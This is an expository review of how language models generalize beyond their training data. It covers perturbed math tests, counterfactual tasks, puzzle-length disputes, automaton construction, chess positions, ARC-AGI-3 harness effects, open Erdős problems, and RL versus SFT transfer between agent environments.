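Changing only the names made little difference to accuracy, and changing the numbers made more. The drops in the third column are weak evidence, however, because the original score is based on only 100 questions and is therefore uncertain by several points. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued for a statistical test that accounts for this uncertainty, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that under that test's assumptions, the drops they reported are not significant.

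They also point to the variation between versions. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets of 100 questions differed by more than 12 points, although they required the same steps. The standard deviation between sets was 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 points expected if the model had answered each question independently with a 79% chance of being right. Random slips could therefore account for all of the variation, though it does show that the model sometimes solves one version of a question and fails another.

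Adding clauses makes a problem longer and harder as well as less familiar. A schoolchild would also make more mistakes on the $18 question than on the $31 one. Fine-tuning a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one extra clause improved its accuracy on such problems but lowered it on problems with two extra clauses.

The irrelevant clause is the most informative change because it adds no necessary step. The models' mistakes look like the result of a shortcut, using every number given, which usually works because nearly every number in an ordinary school problem matters. Adding eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, did not help most models. Some of the irrelevant clauses could mislead people too. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably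 think the donations count. Without human scores on these questions, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the wording.

Every change affected the stronger models of 2024 much less, and o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, kept nearly all of its accuracy on the longer problems. These scores are weak evidence about models released since then.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

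A larger step away from training keeps the task but changes a rule that everyone takes for granted. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in ordinary base 10 but 82 in base 9, where columns carry at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands addition can do both sums, but memorizing base-10 sums is enough for only the first.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied this idea to language models. The correct answer to an input x depends on a set of background assumptions w, so it can be written f_w(x), where f is the task. The test changes w but keeps f and x the same. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the researchers gave GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 11 such tasks under both the usual and the changed assumptions.

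A model might fail because it doesn't understand the changed rule, so the researchers added a comprehension check, a simpler question about the rule itself. For base 9, the question could be which number comes after 8 (the answer is 10). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, yet all the models did substantially worse under the changed rules, with or without step-by-step reasoning. They still did better than chance in most cases, so recall of known answers can't explain all of their performance.

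The comprehension check rules out one alternative explanation for the gap, but the gap could also arise because the changed task is harder. People who have practiced addition in base 10 since childhood are also slower and less accurate in base 9. The gap is still good evidence that part of the models' skill was tied to the usual rules. Testing whether the models depended on those rules more than people do would require human scores on the same items.

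Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, gave six recent models 220 open-ended counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. GPT-5.4 graded the answers on whether their causal claims held together and whether they covered the points expected for each question. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6%. That score leaves room for improvement in such explanations, but the test had no matching questions about the actual world, so it can't show how much the unusual premises lowered the models' scores.

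### Puzzles that become longer as well as harder

The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows how easily problem length can distort such tests. Shojaee and colleagues gave models four kinds of puzzle and made them harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or river-crossing travelers. They compared models that write out long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3.

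On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer words. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, accuracy fell to zero for both. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that long reasoning delays the collapse but that reasoning models have the same fundamental limitations as the others.

A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objects that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out long answers. In the disk puzzle, known as the Tower of Hanoi, moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 8,191 for thirteen. If each move takes ten tokens (the word pieces a model writes), a complete list of moves for thirteen disks needs about 82,000 tokens. A model that can write only 64,000 tokens would fail even if it knew the method perfectly.

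Accuracy can also collapse without any output limit. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.9%, independently of the others, it solves the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the thirteen-disk puzzle 0.03% of the time. The model is equally reliable at each move in both puzzles, but a graph of its accuracy against the number of disks would fall almost to zero, and a reader could easily mistake the drop for a point at which reasoning breaks down.

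Another objection in the reply is that some of the puzzles had no solution, so the scoring program marked models wrong for not solving them. River-crossing puzzles can become impossible as more people are added. In a classic version, no woman may be with other men unless her husband is there, and a boat for three people can take five couples across but not six.

Finally, the reply argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi has very long solutions, but a short rule generates them. Another puzzle may need only a few moves and still require a long search to find them.

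The reply's acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the reply was publicly corrected at least once. But anyone can check the arithmetic and whether a puzzle is solvable, so these arguments don't depend on who wrote them. They show that a score of zero on the largest puzzles is weak evidence of a limit on reasoning, at least where the answer was too long or didn't exist, though they don't show that the models reason well. Whatever its cause, the failure still matters to someone who needs a thousand moves carried out correctly.

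The puzzles also vary in size more than in familiarity. The rule for moving ten disks is the same as the rule for three, and a model has probably seen it many times. These results therefore mainly show how well models carry out long procedures, which is only one of the abilities that can fail under a distribution shift.

### Simple machines for unfamiliar languages

Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested newer models on a standard computer science exercise. The model gets a description of a set of strings and has to design a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly those strings. This is a simple machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one letter at a time. Its current state and the letter it reads determine its next state, and it accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state.

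The researchers collected 90 such exercises from textbooks and university websites and created 180 new ones. They wrote 60 by hand, for example by combining conditions that rarely occur together. For the other 120, they generated random machines and used an algebraic rule, Arden's theorem, to derive an expression for the strings each one accepts. They searched textbooks, code repositories and the web to make sure the new problems weren't already there.

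All three models answered every one of 50 factual questions about automata correctly. On the construction exercises they scored as follows:

| Problems and prompt | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, direct answer | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New, direct answer | 20.7% | 59.1% | 29.3% |
| New, step by step | 16.7% | 51.9% | 23.3% |
| New, several construction methods | 24.1% | Mostly timed out | 54.0% |

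Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on the published problems comes mainly from memory. The drops of 30 to 64 points are far larger than those on GSM1k, but the new problems are also much harder. In their own example, a published problem asks for all strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. The new version asks that the fourth-to-last letter be a and that bb never come before an a. All three models solved the first and failed the second, but the smallest complete machine for the second has 17 states, compared with 8 for the first.

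The researchers classify 74 of the 180 new problems as hard. For the generated problems, this means that the smallest possible machine has at least 13 states. Comparing published and new problems that need equally large machines would be a better test of memory.

The test setup may also have lowered the scores. The published program limits each answer to 4,000 tokens, and answers that timed out counted as failures. Gemini's score rose from 29.3% to 54.0% when the prompt asked it to try several standard construction methods, so its score with the direct prompt understated its ability.

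The size of the required machine doesn't explain every mistake. One of the easy problems asks for strings that begin with b and end in ab, which takes at most five states, but a model built a machine for strings that end in ba. Shelat and colleagues also gave the models up to three hints, starting with strings that their machine had classified wrongly and ending with the exact location of the error. With these hints, the models solved all the easy problems but still got between 39% and 54% of the difficult ones wrong. These failures show limits in the models' ability to build large, consistent structures, so unfamiliarity can explain only part of the gap, and how much is unknown.

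### Chess positions at three levels of familiarity

In chess, researchers can estimate how familiar a position is without access to a model's training data. Common openings appear in millions of recorded games and many books, while most of the roughly 10^43 possible positions have never occurred. The rules are the same in all of them. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to compare models on three classes of 500 positions each:

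- Common openings, which each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Positions after ten random legal moves by each side, none of which is in the database. They still look somewhat like the early part of a game.
- Randomly placed pieces, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Most of these could hardly arise in a real game.

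Each model received the position as a line of text that lists the pieces row by row, and had to name the best move. The chess engine Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the player's position. The unit is the centipawn, one hundredth of the value of a pawn. With e for Stockfish's evaluation from the player's side, the loss is

loss = min( max(0, e_before − e_after), 1000 )

A move with a loss under 10 is practically as good as the engine's choice, and one with a loss well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as getting checkmated.

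The next table gives each model's average loss, with the share of illegal moves in parentheses.

| Model and setting | Common openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (62.8%) | 893 (82.4%) | 989 (95.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14.4%) | 514 (28.0%) | 849 (67.6%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |
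| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |

The GPT figures are for moves written as start and target squares, and the other figures are for moves in standard chess notation. The notation changes the results slightly. In standard notation, for instance, the GPT models without substantial reasoning made illegal moves in at least 70% of positions with randomly placed pieces.

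Pleiss and colleagues compared these scores with two baselines, one of which picks a legal move at random. Because illegal moves were penalized so heavily, this random player did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in every class, and better than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in every class except the openings. When only legal moves counted, GPT-5 lost 26 centipawns per move in the openings, about a quarter of the random player's loss. With randomly placed pieces, none of these three models chose better moves than the random player.

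The other baseline is Leela Chess Zero, a chess neural network that learned by playing against itself. With two seconds per position, it lost an average of 25 centipawns and never made an illegal move. A specialized system can therefore play well in the strange positions.

In one of these positions, White is in check and can escape by moving the king, after which Black can't stop a white pawn from becoming a queen. Leela played that move. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning both made illegal moves elsewhere on the board that left White in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning responded to the check, but with a blunder that lost 992 centipawns.

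### Whether the unfamiliar chess positions are also harder

Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that any player may find it harder to choose a good move in a strange position, so they rely mainly on the illegal moves as evidence. Checking whether a move is legal follows a fixed procedure and requires no judgment, so a player who knows the rules should become slower in a strange position but not break them more often. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023) in which people had to detect checks on boards with letters instead of the usual symbols. The participants took longer, but their error rate stayed below 1%.

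That argument is weaker than it looks, because the positions differ in which rules matter. A player in check must get out of it, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. The player to move was in check in 54% of the positions with randomly placed pieces, compared with 0.4% of the openings. Depending on the model, 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the randomly placed positions were made when the player was in check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in 21.9% of the positions in which it was in check and only 0.9% of the others. Much of the apparent failure to follow the rules in unfamiliar positions is therefore difficulty with one rule that rarely applies in the openings.

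The positions after random moves provide a better comparison. Only 3.4% of them involve a check, nearly all the pieces are still on the board, and the average number of legal moves is 31, compared with 26 in the openings. Yet the share of illegal moves rose from 3% to 21% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, from 2.2% to 17% for Claude and from 0.2% to 8.2% for Gemini. Greater difficulty could hardly explain such large increases, so they are good evidence that the models follow the rules less reliably in unfamiliar positions when they answer quickly. The unusual text describing the position could also contribute, since the researchers tried only one way of encoding the board.

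The claims about move quality need more caution. Pleiss and colleagues measure generalization as the loss in unfamiliar positions divided by the loss in familiar ones, and report that reasoning widened this gap for GPT-5, from a factor of about 16 to about 25. But reasoning reduced the loss everywhere, and the ratio rose because the loss in the openings fell by a larger proportion. By the same measure, GPT-3.5 would have by far the smallest gap, about 1.5, because it played badly everywhere. Pleiss and colleagues do note that the ratio means little for models that play no better than chance in familiar positions. Leela's loss also differed by a factor of about 14 between its best and worst classes of position, so a ratio of 16 may largely reflect how much harder some positions are.

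Their finding that reasoning helps less per token in strange positions has a similar problem. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning used about 3,400 tokens per opening and 17,000 per position with randomly placed pieces. Its loss fell by 77% in the openings and by 65% with random pieces, or 22.5% and 3.8% per 1,000 tokens. Since a loss can't fall by more than 100%, the second figure couldn't have exceeded 5.9% at 17,000 tokens, even with perfect play. The comparison shows that strange positions take more work, as they do for people, but it is poor support for the researchers' suggestion that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization.

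### What the low reasoning settings leave open

Most of the results describe models that answered with little or no reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues chose the lowest available reasoning settings to make the companies' models comparable, but the setting strongly affected GPT-5's results. Moderate reasoning eliminated its illegal moves in positions reached by random moves and cut them from 65% to 12.4% in positions with randomly placed pieces. The study didn't test GPT-5 at its higher settings, or Gemini and Claude with more reasoning.

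Claude's score also depends on the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, which cut off 40% of its answers on randomly placed pieces and almost none elsewhere. The cut-off answers all began with written reasoning, although the prompt asked only for a move and a short explanation in a fixed format. Excluding these answers lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves in random positions from 72% to 54%. Claude still did much worse there than in the openings, but part of its measured failure came from the output limit, as in the puzzle dispute.

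The reasoning setting also affects the conclusion about progress. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in the openings but by only 6% with randomly placed pieces. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models bring smaller gains in unfamiliar situations. But with GPT-5 at moderate reasoning, the loss with randomly placed pieces was 66% lower than GPT-4o's, so progress in unfamiliar positions was slow only with minimal reasoning.

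Pleiss and colleagues suggest several better-controlled experiments. One would give the models a list of all legal moves, to separate knowing the rules from choosing a good move. Another would use rare positions that can arise in real games and match them to common ones in material and number of legal moves. They also propose giving the random positions to human players, to show how much harder these positions are for someone who knows the rules.

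## Tasks created after training or built to be new

An altered benchmark question still resembles its original. Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data can also find material outside it by using problems that people wrote after training ended or by designing tasks around new rules. The later problems are individually new but usually of a familiar kind. Tasks with new rules can be new in kind as well, provided that developers have had no chance to train on them.

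### Problems dated after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the latest material in its training data. Mathematics contests are a good source of problems published after that date because organizers write new ones every year and keep them secret until the contest. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on contests soon after they took place. They found strong signs that problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest, had appeared in training data. But the best models also did well on harder contests from 2025. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

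Those models can't have memorized solutions to problems that were only days old. But they had probably trained on decades of earlier olympiad problems, so this is evidence of skill on new problems from a familiar source. Newly released problems also need to be checked for older versions, because the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos found older web pages with problems closely resembling some from the 2025 AIME.

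*To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's performance on programming contest problems published before and after its training cutoff. GPT-4 was more likely to solve an older problem if it appeared often on the code-sharing site GitHub. This relation disappeared for problems published after the cutoff. The pattern is hard to explain by difficulty alone, and it suggests that exposure had helped GPT-4 with the older problems.

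SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 real software faults for models to repair. OpenAI's audit of February 2026 found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. Of the 138 often-failed problems it examined, at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that reject correct repairs. A score on this benchmark can therefore be too high because of contamination or too low because of faulty tests. A model that scores well above 84% may owe some of its success to training on the repairs that the faulty tests accept.

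The training cutoff also changes with each new model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, so a contest from early 2026 that was new to older models may not be new to this one.

### How accuracy changes with time

Models can also lose accuracy on later material because the world has changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one language model on news up to 2017 and another on an equal amount of news that extended into the test period. The model with older data was worse at predicting articles from 2018 and 2019, and the difference was larger for more recent articles. A larger model did not solve the problem, but continued training on recent text reduced it.

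*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) extended such tests to five datasets, including yearbook portraits, news headlines and hospital records. Across 13 training methods, performance was on average about 20% lower on later data than on data from the training period. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) generated forecasting questions from each day's news. Models were less accurate on more recent events. Supplying relevant news articles raised accuracy but did not stop the decline.

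Part of this decay comes from missing information rather than lost skill. Training data that ends in 2017 can't include the name of a minister who took office in 2019, and making the model larger doesn't add it. Portraits are a better test of skill because the task stays the same while clothes, hairstyles and cameras change.

### What an ARC-AGI task asks

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to make the rules themselves new. Chollet introduced the first one in 2019 to measure how well a system learns new skills, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. One rule might be that every shape slides down until it meets an obstacle. The tasks require no language or specialist knowledge,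 only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry.

| Version | Released | What the solver has to do | Typical time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | About 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Infer several rules that work together | About 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn and win a game that has no instructions | About 8 minutes |

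*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that larger pretrained language models made little progress on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark when they answered directly, and that models of this kind still did poorly in March 2026. Scores rose when developers built models that reason at length before answering. This suggests that scale and broad pretraining were not enough by themselves, though the reasoning models also had extra training.

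Failure on one version of ARC-AGI has not reliably predicted how later models would perform on it. In June 2025, ARC Prize reported that reasoning models from every major laboratory had failed on ARC-AGI-2 and concluded that the field still needed new ideas. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

ARC-AGI-3 presents a game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

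The designers avoided resemblance to existing video games and to each other's work. They considered two games too similar if a single program could win both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs, one for each game. They aimed to keep random play from winning a level more than once in 10,000 attempts. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, and they deliberately gave the private games different mechanics.

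ARC Prize says humans solve 100% of these games, but it counted a game as solvable if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a similar standard for the second version, with two to ten people trying each task. So each game can be solved by some ordinary people, but the typical person does not solve all of them.

### What the score measures

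An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how efficiently a system wins as well as on whether it wins. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system's score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a small allowance for beating the human figure. For h, ARC Prize uses roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first attempt. Only actions in the game count, so a system can think as long as it likes between moves.

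Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. A system that completes the first three levels as efficiently as a person gets 6/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions as a person, it gets 10%. Completing all five levels with twice as many actions would earn it 25%.

The squared term penalizes systems that win by trying everything. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, which scored 12.58% on three hidden games, relied largely on exploring as many actions as possible. It was a small network that learned which actions change the picture.

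### From 0.50% to 62.7% on the standard harness

The next table gives selected scores on the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Model | When tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Launch, March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

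The launch score comes from the April revision of the paper. It means Claude Opus 4.6 rarely completed even the easiest levels efficiently, since completing them efficiently in every five-level game would have earned 6.7%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the newer model did no better.

These scores are not strictly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a change to the standard instructions, which now explicitly invite the model to carry notes forward. Because of the cost, the foundation did not retest the six earlier models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that there was only time to test that model at one reasoning setting. The new wording might account for some of the early progress, but it can't explain the later rise from 7.8% to 62.7%.

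### How the same model also scored 99.9%

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that sends it the current picture, carries out the move it chooses and determines what information it receives on the next turn. The model has no record of earlier turns unless the harness supplies one.

ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company. It carries forward the notes that a model chooses to write, but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a company has built for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the two:

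| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what information it can retain. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher without reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

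In the standard column, Astra oddly did worse with a little reasoning than with none. Without hidden reasoning, it may write more of its thinking in the visible answer, which the standard harness preserves. At the low setting, some of that thinking may move into the hidden part and be lost after each turn. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the large effect of memory.

Of Astra's two best scores, the 62.7% measures how well it plays when it has to decide what to write down, under the same conditions as its competitors. The 99.9% measures how well it plays with the memory that OpenAI provides, which is closer to how customers would use it. The higher score is more informative about robustness, because a model that has worked out the rules and then loses its notes has not failed at something new. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come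 from different harnesses as well as different models.

Earlier models probably also lost points this way. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations tripled its scores. With these settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had completed more than one. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes scores both with and without such settings.

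A harness can also contain the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. This is why ARC Prize distrusts harnesses built for its test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' complaints that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimization. The complaint fits a hand-built harness like Duke's better than the Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize describes as general memory management, not advice about the games.

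### How Astra compares with people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. The organization now finds that once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

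The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level, which makes the comparison more demanding for the model. In other respects, the comparison favors the model. The human players had no notepad, and they earned $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer moves. Players who wanted to finish several games in 90 minutes therefore had good reason to press keys and see what happened. Astra could think at length before each move, at a cost of about $340 per game for the 99.9% run, compared with less than $20 per game for the human testers.

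Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize lists 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in early November 2026, and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on November 17. The list omits the harness used for each score. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% with Anthropic's harness and 79% with the standard one, a new high for the standard harness.

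### New ability or training on similar games

The rise from 0.50% to nearly 100% within eight months has two possible explanations. Frontier models may have become able to work out unfamiliar rules, or developers may have trained them on many similar games once the format was public.

Memorizing the games is an unlikely explanation, since ARC Prize never published the ones it uses for official scores. Those games could still leak, because testing a commercial model means sending them through its developer's servers. Experience with the public games is of limited help on the hidden ones. One entrant in the 2026 competition told ARC Prize that results on public games did not reliably predict the hidden score.

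Training on games of the same kind is much harder to rule out. ARC Prize believes that models were trained on similar tasks, by design or by accident, for the first two versions. A developer can have a model invent new tasks, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The private tasks are then still new, but the training data include many tasks very similar to them.

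The foundation's best evidence is a transcript from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's tasks represent colors by numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colors. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's code. This is good evidence that its training data included ARC tasks, but it doesn't show that anyone generated millions of imitations. Training on imitations does work, since the winners of the 2025 competition used artificial tasks, along with further training during the test, to get a model of 4 billion parameters to 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

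Developers had the chance to do the same for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize released three games in July 2025 (*ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025) and had released 25 by March 2026. Here too, a program can check automatically whether a player has won a level. Claude Opus 5's cutoff of May 2026 is later than both releases. Some of the models could therefore have been trained this way, but this evidence doesn't show that any were.

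Results across the three versions show that success on a familiar format doesn't guarantee success on a new one. In ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on the first version, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has almost the same scores on the first two (96.5% and 83.9%) but scores 72.44% on the third. If the early versions measured a general ability to learn new rules, the two models' scores on the third should be closer. Differences in harness, memory or skill at long games may account for part of the gap, so it doesn't prove that either developer trained on imitations.

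The two explanations are also partly compatible. A model that has practiced on thousands of invented games may have learned how to explore a game and test guesses about its rules, which would be a real skill. But that skill might not carry over to tasks other than small games on a colored grid. The scores therefore justify the claim that the best models can learn new rules within a format that was public before their release, but not that they can do so in formats nobody has seen. ARC Prize points out that its games are predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world, and says that Astra's result is not proof of general intelligence.

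Testing the stronger claim would require a new format and scores taken before developers could respond to it. ARC-AGI-3 briefly met both conditions, and the models tested at launch failed it. However, they faced both unfamiliar rules and a harness that discarded their reasoning, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed to the failure.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems protect against memorized answers in a different way, because training data can't contain an answer that doesn't exist. Epoch AI, a research institute, built its FrontierMath Erdős set from 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two within a fixed budget, and the other models Epoch tested solved none.

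Solving an open problem is strong evidence that a model did more than recall an answer, once someone has checked that the problem was open. In October 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems, but the model had found published solutions that the maintainer of the problem list didn't know about.

We can infer much less from a failure than from a success. Mathematicians have also failed to solve these problems, so 66 failures don't show that Astra loses competence when a problem is new. A difference of two problems is also too small to rank models reliably.

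The fixed set still has an advantage over individual announcements because its results include failures. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in graph theory, but doesn't say how many other problems the model tried. On the standard harness, the same model scored 7.8% on games that people with no special training can solve in minutes.

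## Agents trained by reinforcement learning and moved to new environments

The reasoning models that raised scores on the ARC-AGI tests got much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for success. Developers can build only a limited number of practice environments, but people use the resulting agents in many others. A shopping site and a robot's workbench differ in what the agent sees, what it can do and what counts as success, so moving an agent from one to the other is a larger change than giving it new test questions.

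### Learning from rewards and learning from examples

The usual alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked examples by making each word or action in them more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable rewards doesn't need worked examples. The model makes several attempts at a task, a program checks the outcome of each, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. A common method, GRPO, gives attempt i the weight

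A_i = (R_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where R_i is the attempt's reward. Suppose an agent tries a household task eight times and earns 10 points for each of two successes. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation 4.33, so each success has a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. RL therefore works only on tasks the model can already sometimes do, so developers usually start by training the model to imitate examples.

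### Card games and street directions with changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by changing a rule after training. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model combines the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows a route through city streets. The model used compass directions in training but had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The table gives accuracy under the changed rules in the text-only versions.

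| Task | Before further training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The model trained by SFT had probably learned to answer in compass directions whatever the instructions were, rather than forgotten how to follow a route. The result for RL is also less impressive in the card game, where the model still failed 85% of the time, than in navigation.

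RL also did better than SFT when Chu and colleagues changed what the model saw, for example by training it on black card suits and testing it on red ones. But they still needed some SFT before RL to get the model to answer in a stable format.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar difference on exercises with data structures, such as inserting and deleting items in a list. They trained models on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on lengths up to 30. Models trained by SFT on step-by-step solutions did well at the trained lengths but much worse on longer problems, where models trained by RL held up better.

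However, RL did not teach the models to combine skills they had practiced separately. Models that practiced single insertions and deletions improved little on sequences that mixed the two, while models that practiced whole sequences improved on the sequences and the single steps. Improvement thus depended on the practice tasks as well as on the use of RL rather than SFT.

How well SFT generalizes also depends on the examples used. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap between SFT and RL by filtering those examples. It also cites evidence that small models trained on a stronger model's solutions can reason better than models trained by RL. Comparing RL with SFT on one set of examples therefore can't show that imitation always generalizes worse.

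### From household tasks to web shopping

Much of the evidence that RL generalizes comes from tasks close to the training tasks, such as shopping on eBay after training on Amazon, as Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, point out. They tested larger moves between four text-based environments:

- ALFWorld, where the agent does household tasks by giving commands such as "open fridge"
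- WebShop, where it searches a store for a product that matches a request
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target without getting it stuck
- SciWorld, a simulated laboratory

They trained Llama 3.1 8B in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. In both training and testing, some agents wrote out their reasoning before each action and others gave only the action. The next table shows success rates for agents trained on household tasks.

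| Agent | Household tasks | Web shopping | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% |
| After RL with reasoning | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% |
| After RL without reasoning | 73.2% | 1.0% | 6.5% |

Without reasoning, the agent still did well on household tasks but almost never bought the right product. Even with reasoning, it shopped worse than before RL, so reasoning preserved most of an existing skill rather than creating a new one. From this starting model, RL with reasoning in any one of the four environments lowered success in the other three.

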